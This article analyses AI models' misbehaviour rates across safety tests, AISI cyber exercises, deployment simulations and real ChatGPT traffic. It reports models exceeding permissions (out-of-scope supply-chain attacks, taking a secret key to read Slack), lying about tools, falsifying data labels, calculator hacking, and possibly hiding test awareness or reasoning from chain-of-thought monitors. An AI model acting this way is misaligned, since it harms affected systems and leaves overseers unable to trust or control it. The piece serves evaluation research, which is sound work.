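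Auto-review narrowed the gap between OpenAI's two models, as the confirmation policy had. It lowered Sol's rate from 22.0% to 4.3% and Astra's from 2.4% to 1.8%, leaving a 2.4-fold reduction from Sol to Astra.

Astra probably did not avoid harm by abandoning its tasks, because that would have lowered its score on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer. Astra scored 72.6% on it, and Sol scored 65.7%.

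In Anthropic's tests with impossible computer tasks, Claude Mythos Preview also used fewer unapproved workarounds than Opus 4.6. The 1.9-fold reduction from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 comes from OpenAI's tasks, which always had a safe solution, so the two results measure different things.

There is no comparable result for Google's models. OpenAI's table has a column for Gemini 3.8 Flash but no score for it on this benchmark, and Google's card for Gemini 3.1 Pro does not compare how models handle permissions.

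### Permissions that change during a task

Most of these tests set one task with fixed limits. In longer work the limits can change, and an agent may carry on with something it is no longer allowed to do. OpenAI tested this with dots, its always-on agents. In each run, something changed partway through, such as the user withdrawing a permission. The agents behaved correctly in 45 of 49 runs.

They passed all 17 runs in which the change in permission was explicit and failed 4 of the other 32 (12.5%). This fits the difference between Auto-review refusals and ambiguous warnings, but there are too few runs to be sure. With no failures in 17 runs, the true failure rate could still be as high as 16%, which is above the rate in the other runs.

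In another test, the agents worked through a series of related tasks whose limits often changed without announcement. They had to infer the current limits from business records and earlier decisions. None of the agents caused a severe breach, but 8.6% of seven-task runs and 19.7% of twelve-task runs included a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. If every task carried the same independent risk, 8.6% over seven tasks would become about 14% over twelve. The higher observed rate suggests that the agents track limits less reliably as the work goes on, although chance could explain part of the difference.

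OpenAI gives no rates for an older model on these two tests, so the results can't show a reduction. But they show that an agent which very rarely breaks rules on single tasks can still regularly exceed its permissions when it works for days without supervision.

### AISI's simulated attacks

AISI tested whether models stay within the scope of a difficult cybersecurity exercise when earlier attempts have failed and internet access appears to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet, so no real system was at risk. AISI looked for supply-chain attacks, which the exercise did not ask for. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software that others rely on.

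Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and the older GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The fold reduction from Sol to Astra is 0.2×, meaning the behaviour became 4.6 times as common. AISI describes the result as more frequent unsanctioned attack activity than in previous OpenAI models.

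Both percentages are consistent with 48 runs per model, in which Astra completed 14 attacks and Sol completed 3. If that was the number of runs, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 1.4-fold to 15-fold. So the behaviour probably became more common, but it is unclear by how much.

The Astra card includes a lower figure from AISI's tests. OpenAI writes that Astra showed this behaviour in 60 of 499 samples (12.0%) when the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in scope, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more explicitly ruled it out. The change in wording reduced the rate 30-fold (confidence interval about 7-fold to 120-fold).

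The difference between 12.0% and 29.2% probably comes from the choice of scenarios or from how AISI counted an attack. AISI published its results almost four weeks after the card, and it had been running follow-up experiments. Dividing a rate from one set of results by a rate from the other would therefore not be meaningful.

### Why AISI's results differ from OpenAI's

Unclear instructions explain part of the disagreement. When AISI more explicitly ruled out using the internet, Astra's rate was close to the 0% found in several of OpenAI's tests. When the instructions didn't mention it, Astra's rate was closer to the 19% for ambiguous warnings. But OpenAI gives no rate for Sol under AISI's stricter wording, so it is unclear whether Astra would behave better than Sol under that wording. The honeypot test doesn't fit this explanation, because Astra left the honeypot alone although nothing blocked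 access to it.

Differences in skill probably explain another part. A model can complete an attack only if it is both willing and able to. Suppose Sol and Astra both attempt an attack in 30% of runs, but Sol succeeds in one attempt out of five while Astra nearly always succeeds. Sol would complete attacks in 6% of runs and Astra in almost 30%, even though they were equally willing to exceed their permissions.

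GPT-6 Astra is much better than Sol at attacking networks. AISI also assigned the models to attack a simulated company network with strong defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra took control of the network in every completed run and Sol in none.

The honeypot test is better evidence of willingness to exceed permissions than a count of completed supply-chain attacks, because it depends much less on skill. Sol succeeded in most of its honeypot attacks, so its weaker abilities hid little misbehaviour. Astra is more skilled, so inability is very unlikely to explain its result of zero.

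But skill may not account for the whole increase in AISI's test. AISI found that Astra completed more attacks than the older models and also engaged more often in a range of unsanctioned activities, including deceiving software developers. Some of those activities take less skill than a complete attack.

Before attacking, Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, according to OpenAI, while Help Net Security reports that Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. No person was there to answer, and an automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval. In some cases, it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

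Going ahead after asking for permission and getting no clear answer is still a failure, as it would be for an employee. But in ordinary use a person might have refused and Astra might then have stopped, so AISI's test may overstate how often Astra would exceed its permissions under supervision. The test is more relevant to agents that run overnight or for weeks, when often nobody is available to answer.

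It is also unclear whether Astra believed its environment was real. In its chain of thought, it often considered that the environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the targets were fake, the results would be much weaker evidence of how it would act against real systems. But AISI points out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before taking out-of-scope actions, a mistake that can lead to real damage.

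AISI's *Incident Report* describes agents that took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of AISI's routine cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named several systems as out of scope. But AISI had left internet access on so that the agents could download tools.

OpenAI writes that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in 2 of the 19 events that AISI identified, and that models from another developer were involved in the other 17. AISI later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack in the incident. The events show that a model can go beyond the scope of a test when its actions reach real people, but the counts can't be used to compare how likely each model is to exceed its permissions, because they also depend on how many runs each model had.

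## Do reductions found in tests appear in real use?

Reductions found in stress tests often appear in real use too, but they are usually smaller, and sometimes the rate in real use rises even though it fell in the test. The best evidence comes from OpenAI, whose researchers compared stress tests and deployment simulations with real ChatGPT traffic for four successive models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4.

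### How the choice of prompts can create a reduction

A test built from an old model's failures can show a reduction even when the new model fails just as often in use. Suppose both models answer the same 10,000 prompts and each fails on 500 of them (5%). They fail on 200 of the same prompts, but the other 300 failures differ, perhaps because the old model tends to invent court cases and the new one medical studies. If the developer builds a test from the 500 prompts that the old model failed, the old model fails all 500 and the new model fails 200, a 2.5-fold reduction.

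A test built from the new model's failures would give the opposite result, with 200 failures for the old model and 500 for the new one (0.4×). If the developer had three equally reliable models in a row and built the test from the middle one's failures, that model would look worse than both the one before it and the one after it.

Rerunning the old model on the selected prompts removes only the part of this effect due to chance. The test still over-represents the old model's lasting weaknesses and omits weaknesses that only the new model has.

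This effect could affect OpenAI's tests on flagged conversations and on "challenging" prompts, because OpenAI drew the prompts for both from conversations that its existing models had handled badly.

### OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, all in their slower reasoning versions. The researchers left out enterprise accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results provide little evidence about how the models handle documents that fail to load.

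The researchers tracked 20 categories of behaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, eight are forms of deception or reward hacking, and one is the model writing in its reasoning that it is being tested. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the real rates, but revised the forecasts after the model's release because they had improved the simulation. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the real results were known.

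Williams and colleagues compared how well simulation and OpenAI's stress tests predicted whether nine kinds of disallowed content would become more or less common over three model changes, which gives 27 cases. In 13 of them, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, while the stress tests did so in 7, about as many as expected by chance. Across all 27 cases, simulation was right in 20 and the stress tests in 16.

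Three of the stress tests' six misses concerned extremism. No model ever failed that test, so it could not show a change in either direction. Without those three cases, the stress tests were right in 7 of 10 and look less like guesswork, though simulation still did better, with 9 of 10.

The table gives the real rates per 100,000 replies.

| Disallowed content | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | Fold reduction, GPT-5 → GPT-5.4 |
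|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 | 0.6× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 | 2.2× |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 | 0.5× |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 31.0 | 23.6 | 13.2 | 11.4 | 2.7× |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 | 0.3× |
| Graphic violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 | 0.6× |
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 1.5× |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 | 9.4 | 7.2 | 12.3 | 0.2× |
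| Extremism | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 | below 0.1× |

Six of the nine rates were higher for GPT-5.4 than for GPT-5. Williams and colleagues give rates for two more categories, but only for the last two models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Between them, the rate of encouraging emotional reliance rose from 12.6 to 32.1 per 100,000, and the rate of reinforcing delusional or manic beliefs rose from 3.5 to 5.2.

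Rates in real use can also change without a new model, because people's questions change and OpenAI adjusts its instructions to the model. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. The smaller changes in the table may therefore have little to do with the models.

### Smaller reductions in real use

GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1 on the stress test in every category where either model failed at all. In real use the improvement was much smaller:

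| GPT-5.1 → GPT-5.2 | Fold reduction in the stress test | Fold reduction in real use |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 9.7× | 1.3× |
| Hate | 7.6× | 2.1× |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 2.1× | 1.8× |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.0× | 0.8× |
| Sexual content | 1.7× | 0.6× |
| Graphic violence | 1.6× | 1.0× |
| Harassment | 1.5× | 1.3× |
| Self-harm | 1.5× | 1.1× |

The geometric mean reduction is 2.6× in the stress test and 1.2× in real use. Going by the test, failures should have fallen by more than half, but they fell by about a seventh. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, the stress-test rate also fell 3.6× for self-harm and from 7.7% to zero for non-violent wrongdoing, while the real rates fell only 1.4× and 1.2×. In all ten cases where a stress test showed a reduction, the real rate fell by less or did not fall.

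The selection effect may explain part of the difference. GPT-5.1 did worse on the stress tests than both GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 in all eight categories, although its rates in real use were lower than GPT-5's in four of them. We would expect this if many of the prompts came from conversations that GPT-5.1 had handled badly. But OpenAI doesn't say which models' failures it used, and GPT-5.1 may have performed worse on difficult prompts in general. Training on similar prompts could also have improved GPT-5.2's test results more than its behavior in ordinary conversations.

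Simulations predicted the size of the real changes more accurately than stress tests did. Excluding extremism, the published rates allow 24 comparisons between a predicted ratio and a real one. The median error was a factor of about 1.8 for ratios from the stress tests and about 1.3 for ratios from two simulations.

One reason for simulation's advantage may be that models rarely recognise it as a test. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of transcripts from conventional tests, including tests of scheming and reward hacking. The conventional tests did not include OpenAI's challenging prompts, which also come from real conversations, so test recognition probably does not explain the errors in the stress tests above.

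### How far this applies to deception

Williams and colleagues had no stress-test forecasts for deception, so the score of 7 out of 13 does not show how well deception tests predict real use. There is some reason to expect them to predict it less well than the disallowed-content tests, which use real conversations, because many of OpenAI's deception tests create unusual situations, such as a search tool that never works. But a test of one specific habit may predict that habit well even if it predicts little about deception in general.

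The evidence from earlier OpenAI models is mixed. From o3 to GPT-5, deception fell in both tests and real conversations. From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, it fell in real conversations but rose in several tests.

For the simulations, there are forecasts and real rates for deception. The table gives both per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Real fold reduction |
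|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 0.8× |
| Claiming to have completed a task | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 | 1.0× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.0× |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 0.3× |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 | 1.4× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 2.6× |
| Claiming to work in the background | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 | 1.9× |
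| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 0.3× |
| Mentioning that it is being tested | 10.3 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 4.7× |

The forecasts were on the correct side of GPT-5.2's real rate in seven of the nine categories, all except fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

Lying about tools, which means misstating what a tool returned or inventing a result, became more than three times as common with GPT-5.4. The simulation forecast this very closely using conversations from GPT-5.2's users, so the increase probably came from the model and not from a change in what people asked.

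Excluding the last row, the combined rate of deception labels rose 19%, from about 954 per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.2 to 1,131 for GPT-5.4, although one reply can receive several labels. Most of the increase came from lying about tools. A developer that reported only needless confirmations and claims of background work could have described GPT-5.4 as about twice as honest as GPT-5.2.

### What a typical error of 1.5× means

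*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's own summary of the study, gives the median error of the forecasts as 1.5×. If a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7. Half of the forecasts were further off, and the worst errors were around tenfold or more.

An error this large matters a great deal when the claimed reduction is also 1.5-fold. Suppose the old model's real rate is 15 per 100,000 and the simulation forecasts 10 for the new one. If the forecast is off by 1.5×, the new model's real rate is either 15, which is no reduction, or 6.7, a 2.25-fold reduction.

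If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a median error of 1.5× means that about 95% of forecasts fall within a factor of 3.2 of the truth. The forecast reduction would then have to exceed 3.2× before one could be confident that the behaviour had become less common at all. The threshold should be somewhat higher still, because very large errors were more frequent than a bell curve would predict.

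Comparing two models' simulated rates cancels out errors that affect both in the same proportion. The typical error found above for such ratios is 1.3×, so a simulated 1.5-fold reduction would usually correspond to a real one of between 1.1× and 2×. The 1.3× figure comes from disallowed content, though, and the error may be larger for behaviours that depend on tools.

OpenAI used this kind of comparison to predict that, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, false claims of completed work in ChatGPT would fall by about 30% (1.4×) and concealed uncertainty by 10% (1.1×). It counted a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not adjust for testing many categories. If ten categories were tested and none had really changed, about one would be expected to appear significant. The predicted reductions may be real, but they are small compared with the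 method's errors.

Researchers outside OpenAI can make rougher forecasts of this kind. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. They correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 63.9% of cases, against 50% for guessing. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Outsiders could use WildChat to compare models from different companies, but only large differences would be convincing.

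### Where the forecasts failed

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation-based forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the assumption that the real rate in every category would stay the same as GPT-5.2's. Simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall on the statistical measure they had chosen in advance. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about two times in three.

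The simulation's forecast was closer than a forecast of no change in 8 of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×. It was closer in only 3 of the 9 others, where little changed and a forecast of no change is hard to beat. The researchers reasonably consider the larger changes the most important, but a developer doesn't know before release which categories will have them.

The overall result also depends heavily on fabricated facts, one of the most common behaviours. The simulation forecast a rate of 127.2 per 100,000, far below the real 322.3, while GPT-5.2's rate of 267.7 was much closer. Without this category, the simulation would have been slightly more accurate overall than GPT-5.2's rates. The researchers first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 by mistake, which made the simulation look better, and corrected it after seeing the results.

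The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which a model does a calculation with its browser tool and then behaves as though it had searched the web. If a user asks how much a 4% pay rise adds to a salary of 38,000, for example, the answer may be correct, but the model misleads the user about where it came from. Training had presumably rewarded the model for appearing to search.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI reports that it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour found in any of the models studied. When the researchers later ran an automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, they found calculator hacking, so OpenAI could have discovered it before release. A stress test built from older models' failures would not have been designed to detect it.

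But simulation then underestimated how common calculator hacking would be in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate was 11.0, so OpenAI would have expected a 6.5-fold reduction, but calculator hacking became 3.2 times as common.

Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT, not to changes in what users asked. They found this by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which removes any difference in the questions. With a perfect simulation, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5×. They suspect the main problem was the software that generated the replies, which they have since changed.

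OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in its later simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than a count from real conversations, because the earlier simulation had also shown almost none.

Simulation is also unsuitable for very rare behaviour. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less often than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear even in a simulation of one million conversations, so developers still need stress tests to look for it.

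### Simulated coding work

OpenAI has used the same approach to compare its newest models in Codex, its coding agent. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees and had GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each redo the final turn, which can include many actions. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the simulation is meant to predict, so another language model imitated the tools' responses and ran code in a copy of the original workspace. A monitor then read each model's reasoning and rated any misbehaviour from 0 to 4.

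A rating of 3 means a reasonable user would probably not expect the behaviour and would strongly object to it. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. Without asking permission, Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI reserves a rating of 4 for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan, and neither model received a 4.

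Sol received 73 flags rated 3 or higher and Astra received 34, a 2.1-fold reduction. If the two counts are independent, the 95% confidence interval is 1.4× to 3.2×. The true interval may be somewhat narrower because both models did the same tasks. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reduction, but it is unclear whether serious misbehaviour fell by a third or two thirds.

Minor flags, rated 1 or 2, were far more common and fell less. OpenAI ran the same comparison for GPT-6 Sol on a slightly smaller set of tasks:

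| Models | Serious flags | Fold reduction (95% interval) | Tasks with minor flags | Fold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Astra | 73 → 34 | 2.1× (1.4× to 3.2×) | 19.46% → 13.62% | 1.4× |
| GPT-5.6 Sol → GPT-6 Sol | 66 → 42 | 1.6× (1.1× to 2.3×) | 19.67% → 14.80% | 1.3× |

These reductions are much smaller than those in OpenAI's targeted tests, where Astra's rates of deception fell 4-fold or more and several kinds of rule-breaking fell to zero. One would expect this difference if OpenAI had mainly reduced the specific behaviours it tests for, since the simulation covers whatever OpenAI's employees happened to be working on.

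Flags fell for some kinds of misbehaviour and rose for others. Flags for deception, concealed uncertainty, reward hacking and leaking data fell with Astra, but flags for searching for credentials rose. With GPT-6 Sol, flags for ignoring instructions, concealed uncertainty and deception fell the most, while flags for leaking data rose. OpenAI does not give the size of these changes in its text.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work, which several models had done. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol (a 2.3× reduction). Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore does not explain the reduction, but a model may recognise a test without saying so in its reasoning. The monitor could also miss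 more of Astra's misbehaviour than Sol's, because Astra's reasoning reveals less about what it is doing.

Using Sol as the baseline also makes the reduction look larger. In OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work before Sol's release, Sol took seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of Sol's real use inside the company showed an increase of similar size. OpenAI had reported a rate of 0.01% for such actions for each of the two models before Sol, compared with 0.135% for Sol and 0.063% for Astra in the later simulation. OpenAI changed the tasks and the monitor in between, so the earlier rates are not directly comparable with the later ones. But Astra's improvement on Sol at least partly reverses an increase, and it is not known whether Astra behaves better than GPT-5.5 did in this kind of work.

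## Do the reductions come from better aims, specific fixes or concealment?

GPT-6 Astra's results are consistent with a mixture of general improvement and fixes for particular faults. Its misbehaviour fell most in tests that resemble known faults, fell much less in simulated coding work, and rose in one outside test. Concealment remains possible, but test recognition alone could explain the largest measured reduction only if Astra had recognised almost every run as a test, often without writing so in its reasoning.

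### What each explanation predicts

A model's aims are what its training has disposed it to pursue across many situations, such as giving users an accurate account of its work or getting a high score. If a developer has improved these aims, misbehaviour should fall about as much in situations the training did not cover as in those it did. Suppose the training included broken search tools but no damaged files. An assistant that had learned to report its work accurately would mention both a broken search tool and a spreadsheet with half its rows missing.

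If the developer has only fixed specific faults, misbehaviour should fall steeply in cases similar to those used in training and little elsewhere. For example, an assistant trained to report a broken search tool would do so, but would still make up missing rows in a table.

Training can lead a model to conceal its misbehaviour without the model planning to, because training can only penalise the misbehaviour that a grader detects. Suppose an old model hacks 20% of its tasks, half of them blatantly and half subtly, and the grader catches 90% of the blatant hacks and 10% of the subtle ones. The measured hack rate is 10%. The developer trains against the hacks the grader caught, and the new model hacks just as often but always subtly. The measured rate is now 2%, a fivefold reduction, although the true rate is still 20%.

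A model can also learn to behave well only when it expects someone to check. Either way, misbehaviour should fall where detection is likely but persist elsewhere. If the model behaves well because it recognises tests, it should also mention tests and graders more often in its reasoning, unless it has stopped writing such thoughts down.

| Explanation | Tests close to the training | Unfamiliar tests | Misbehaviour that is hard to detect |
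|---|---|---|---|
| Better aims | Large fall | Similar fall | Similar fall |
| Specific fixes | Large fall | Little or no fall | Little or no fall, unless close to the training |
| Concealment | Large fall | Large fall if the model expects a check | Little or no fall |

Results for the last column would be the most useful for telling better aims from concealment, but they are the hardest to get. Researchers need a situation where the model has reason to think nobody will notice what it does, but where they can still establish what it did.

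### The dispute over Astra

OpenAI advertised Astra as "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", which the news site Transformer called irresponsible given the doubts about the evidence. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, was not encouraged by the drop in failure rates from high to almost zero in one generation. In a comment that Transformer quotes, he compared this to whack-a-mole and saw signs of "papering over specific problems rather than solving the underlying misaligned drives".

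Greenblatt also described how this could happen. A developer detects particular hacks, trains against them and then measures progress with similar tests. The new model may pursue a high score as strongly as the old one did, but has learned that the scorer catches more kinds of cheating. He still guessed that Astra was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so his disagreement with OpenAI is mainly about how much the test results prove.

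He had made a similar complaint in April 2026, writing in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 often seemed much more misaligned in practice than he would have expected from their system cards. This is one researcher's experience and not a measured rate, but it is what one would expect if developers mostly improve the behaviours they test.

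Kai Chen, OpenAI's head of alignment, replied that Astra's improvements came from general techniques OpenAI had been developing long before the Hugging Face attack. He said that the honeypot test, in which a model can steal a planted flag instead of solving its assigned problem, was outside the distribution of Astra's reinforcement learning. He also pointed to improvements on deception tests, computer-use tasks and deployment simulations, and denied that OpenAI optimises its models for its alignment tests. But he conceded that the system card should have explained better where the improvements came from.

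Help Net Security's August 2026 report, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, gives his account some support. It reports that OpenAI was extending its alignment techniques to more stages of training. This included using better reward models, the programs that score a model's attempts, to discourage unsafe behaviour across many tasks and environments.

OpenAI revised the card on 9 September, six days after publishing it, to clarify how the tests relate to Astra's training. The Auto-review and warnings tests came after the training. OpenAI does not say the same of the honeypot test, only that it built no honeypot training tasks to target that test. It presents the honeypot as a test of whether the effect of penalizing cheating in other tasks carries over.

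The revision rules out the simplest version of Greenblatt's worry, that OpenAI trained Astra on the tests themselves. But a test written after training can still pose the same kind of problem that the model saw in training. If Astra's training often punished models for taking a shortcut through somebody else's system, the honeypot tests for behavior that Astra had already been trained to avoid.

### What the uneven reductions show

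If Greenblatt's explanation is right, reductions should be uneven, and Astra's are. They are largest in tests of known faults, such as the honeypot, while serious flags in simulated coding work only halved. Earlier models show the same pattern. GPT-5's deception rates fell most on tests that resembled its training. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped cheating on Anthropic's problems that invite hacking, but still cheated on more than half of the impossible problems.

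However, better aims could also produce uneven reductions, because a model that respects every limit it understands will still make mistakes when a limit is vague. That could explain why Astra did better with Auto-review refusals than with warnings, even though the two tests are equally new and have similar settings.

Grading mistakes could also explain some of the unevenness. If 20 of each model's serious flags in the simulated coding work were mistakes, the true counts would be 53 for Sol and 14 for Astra, a 3.8-fold reduction instead of a 2.1-fold one. OpenAI's honeypot test is less prone to this problem because it is easier to establish that a model attacked a particular server than that it overstepped a vague request.

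AISI's result is harder to reconcile with a general improvement in aims. In its simulated exercise, which was based on a different incident from the one behind OpenAI's honeypot, Astra completed out-of-scope attacks more often than Sol. OpenAI reports that in a subset of runs likely to produce such attacks, Astra considered the scope of the exercise in its reasoning every time and still often attacked targets outside it. Astra's greater skill explains part of the increase in completed attacks, but not why a model with much better aims would go ahead after considering the limits. It could have done so if it believed that the targets were fake.

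AISI got a more favourable result in its other alignment test. It placed Astra in a simulated AI company and found no cases of the model sabotaging safety research unprompted. AISI cautions that its tests cover only a small range of undesired behaviour.

### Is a fall to zero bad news?

Zvi Mowshowitz, a newsletter writer, thinks a very large reduction can be worse news than a moderate one. He would have welcomed a fall of up to about 50 to 75% in Sol's rate of honeypot attacks. Larger falls make him increasingly suspicious, and a rate near zero alarms him. He argues that older models misbehaved openly even when they were certain to be caught, so a model that suddenly stops in those situations may have learned when it would be caught.

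Isaac King objected that Mowshowitz would have read any number as bad news. That is not so, and the position is logically consistent. A result supports whichever explanation made it more likely, and the most likely result under better aims may be a moderate fall. Suppose someone considers better aims and concealment equally plausible before seeing the result, and assigns these invented probabilities:

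| Result | If aims improved | If the model conceals | What the result favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall of 50–75% | 50% | 20% | Better aims, 2.5 to 1 |
| Fall to zero | 20% | 60% | Concealment, 3 to 1 |
| Anything else | 30% | 20% | Better aims, 1.5 to 1 |

The conclusion depends almost entirely on the 20% in the second row, which is probably too low for a clear-cut temptation. An honest cashier never steals from the till, rather than just stealing half as often as a dishonest one. If a model with better aims would also score zero 60% of the time, the zero favours neither explanation. Mowshowitz's suspicion is therefore more reasonable for ambiguous tests, where even a well-meaning model should sometimes fail, than for the honeypot, where the model should know that the target is off limits.

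Whether a fall crosses a fixed threshold also depends on how often a company releases models. Two successive falls of 75% would each count as good news, but together they amount to a 94% fall, which would count as a warning if it came in one release. This is a problem even if Mowshowitz is worried about suddenness, because the same gradual improvement will look sudden if a company skips a release.

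The smaller GPT-6 models give another reason to doubt that Astra scored zero because it is unusually good at spotting traps. GPT-6 Luna, the smallest of the three, never attacked the honeypot either, although its predecessor did so in about a fifth of runs. OpenAI used the same types of data and training for all three models. If that training had taught them to avoid such targets, all three would score zero whether or not they recognised the trap. Luna's result makes it less likely that Astra avoided the honeypot through elaborate calculation, but it doesn't show whether the training produced better aims or a narrow aversion to such targets.

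Mowshowitz also reads OpenAI's charts as showing that Sol reasoned in its chain of thought about how it would be graded in 97.6% of honeypot runs, and Astra in only about half. He infers that Astra thought about grading in the other half too, but kept this out of its chain of thought.

Sol's behaviour weakens this argument. OpenAI reports that Sol's reasoning included how the honeypot had been constructed, but Sol still attacked in more than half of the runs, so recognising the trap did not reliably stop it. When Astra reasoned about grading, it mostly considered whether the task was intentionally impossible, which is a reasonable question about a problem it almost never solved.

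Treating rare mentions of graders as a sign that a model is hiding its thoughts about them is also a problem. If frequent mentions are taken to show that the model is playing to the test, then no result could count against concealment. Mowshowitz does have independent grounds for suspecting hidden reasoning, because OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than Sol's did. A lack of suspicious reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for earlier models, but the reasoning is also less useful as evidence of bad behaviour.

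### How much would Astra have had to recognise?

OpenAI uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how its work will be graded, rewarded or monitored. "Oversight gaming" is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result, for example by leaving a honeypot alone only because an examiner might be watching. GPT-5.4 Thinking labels both from the chain of thought. OpenAI cautions that the oversight gaming label rests on interpretation, since a model may mention the examiner but behave well for another reason.

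On both measures, Astra was sometimes above Sol and sometimes below it. If the reductions came simply from concealment, metagaming should rise wherever misbehaviour fell. The results don't show that, though both measures count only what the model writes down.

In Apollo Research's test with false data labels, the rate fell from 36% for Sol to 0.17% for Astra. We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much unwritten recognition of the test would be needed to explain the drop. OpenAI reports 36 of 100 runs for Sol, though one online commentary gives the rate as 0.36%, which would make the reduction only about twofold.

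If Astra were as willing as Sol to falsify data and refrained only when it recognised a test, it would have had to recognise 99.5% of the runs (1 − 0.17/36) to bring the rate down from 36% to 0.17%. Across Apollo's tests, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. So concealment alone could explain the fall only if Astra recognised nearly every run as a test but mentioned this in about half.

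That could happen if the scenario was obviously artificial. But then Sol would presumably have often recognised it too, and Sol falsified labels in more than a third of its runs.

The few false labels that remained look purposeful rather than random. A rate of 17 in 10,000 would produce about 34 in the 20,000 runs whose prompt explained how false data would harm models' welfare, but there were none. This suggests that Astra falsified data when doing so seemed to serve models' welfare, and stopped when it learned otherwise. If so, a low average rate doesn't rule out frequent falsification in situations where the same motive is stronger.

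The calculation shows that Astra expressed awareness too rarely for that alone to explain the result, but it can't measure any awareness that Astra didn't express. So it doesn't contradict Apollo's view that low rates are weak evidence when awareness is high.

For test recognition to explain the halving of serious flags in simulated coding work, Astra would have had to recognise a smaller share of the tasks as simulated. That share is 53%, assuming Astra was as prone to misbehave as Sol but never did so in tasks it recognised. It mentioned being tested in 9.6% of them. OpenAI also gave Sol pairs of transcripts, one original and one simulated with Astra, and asked which was real. Sol picked the original 57.4% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. A judge that recognised 15% of the pairs and guessed on the rest would score about the same.

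These figures make it unlikely that recognising simulations explains the whole halving, although Astra may be better at it than Sol. Concealment from the monitor is harder to rule out, because the monitor relied largely on the chain of thought. If the share of serious misbehaviour it detected was only 47% as large for Astra as for Sol, the two models' true rates would be equal.

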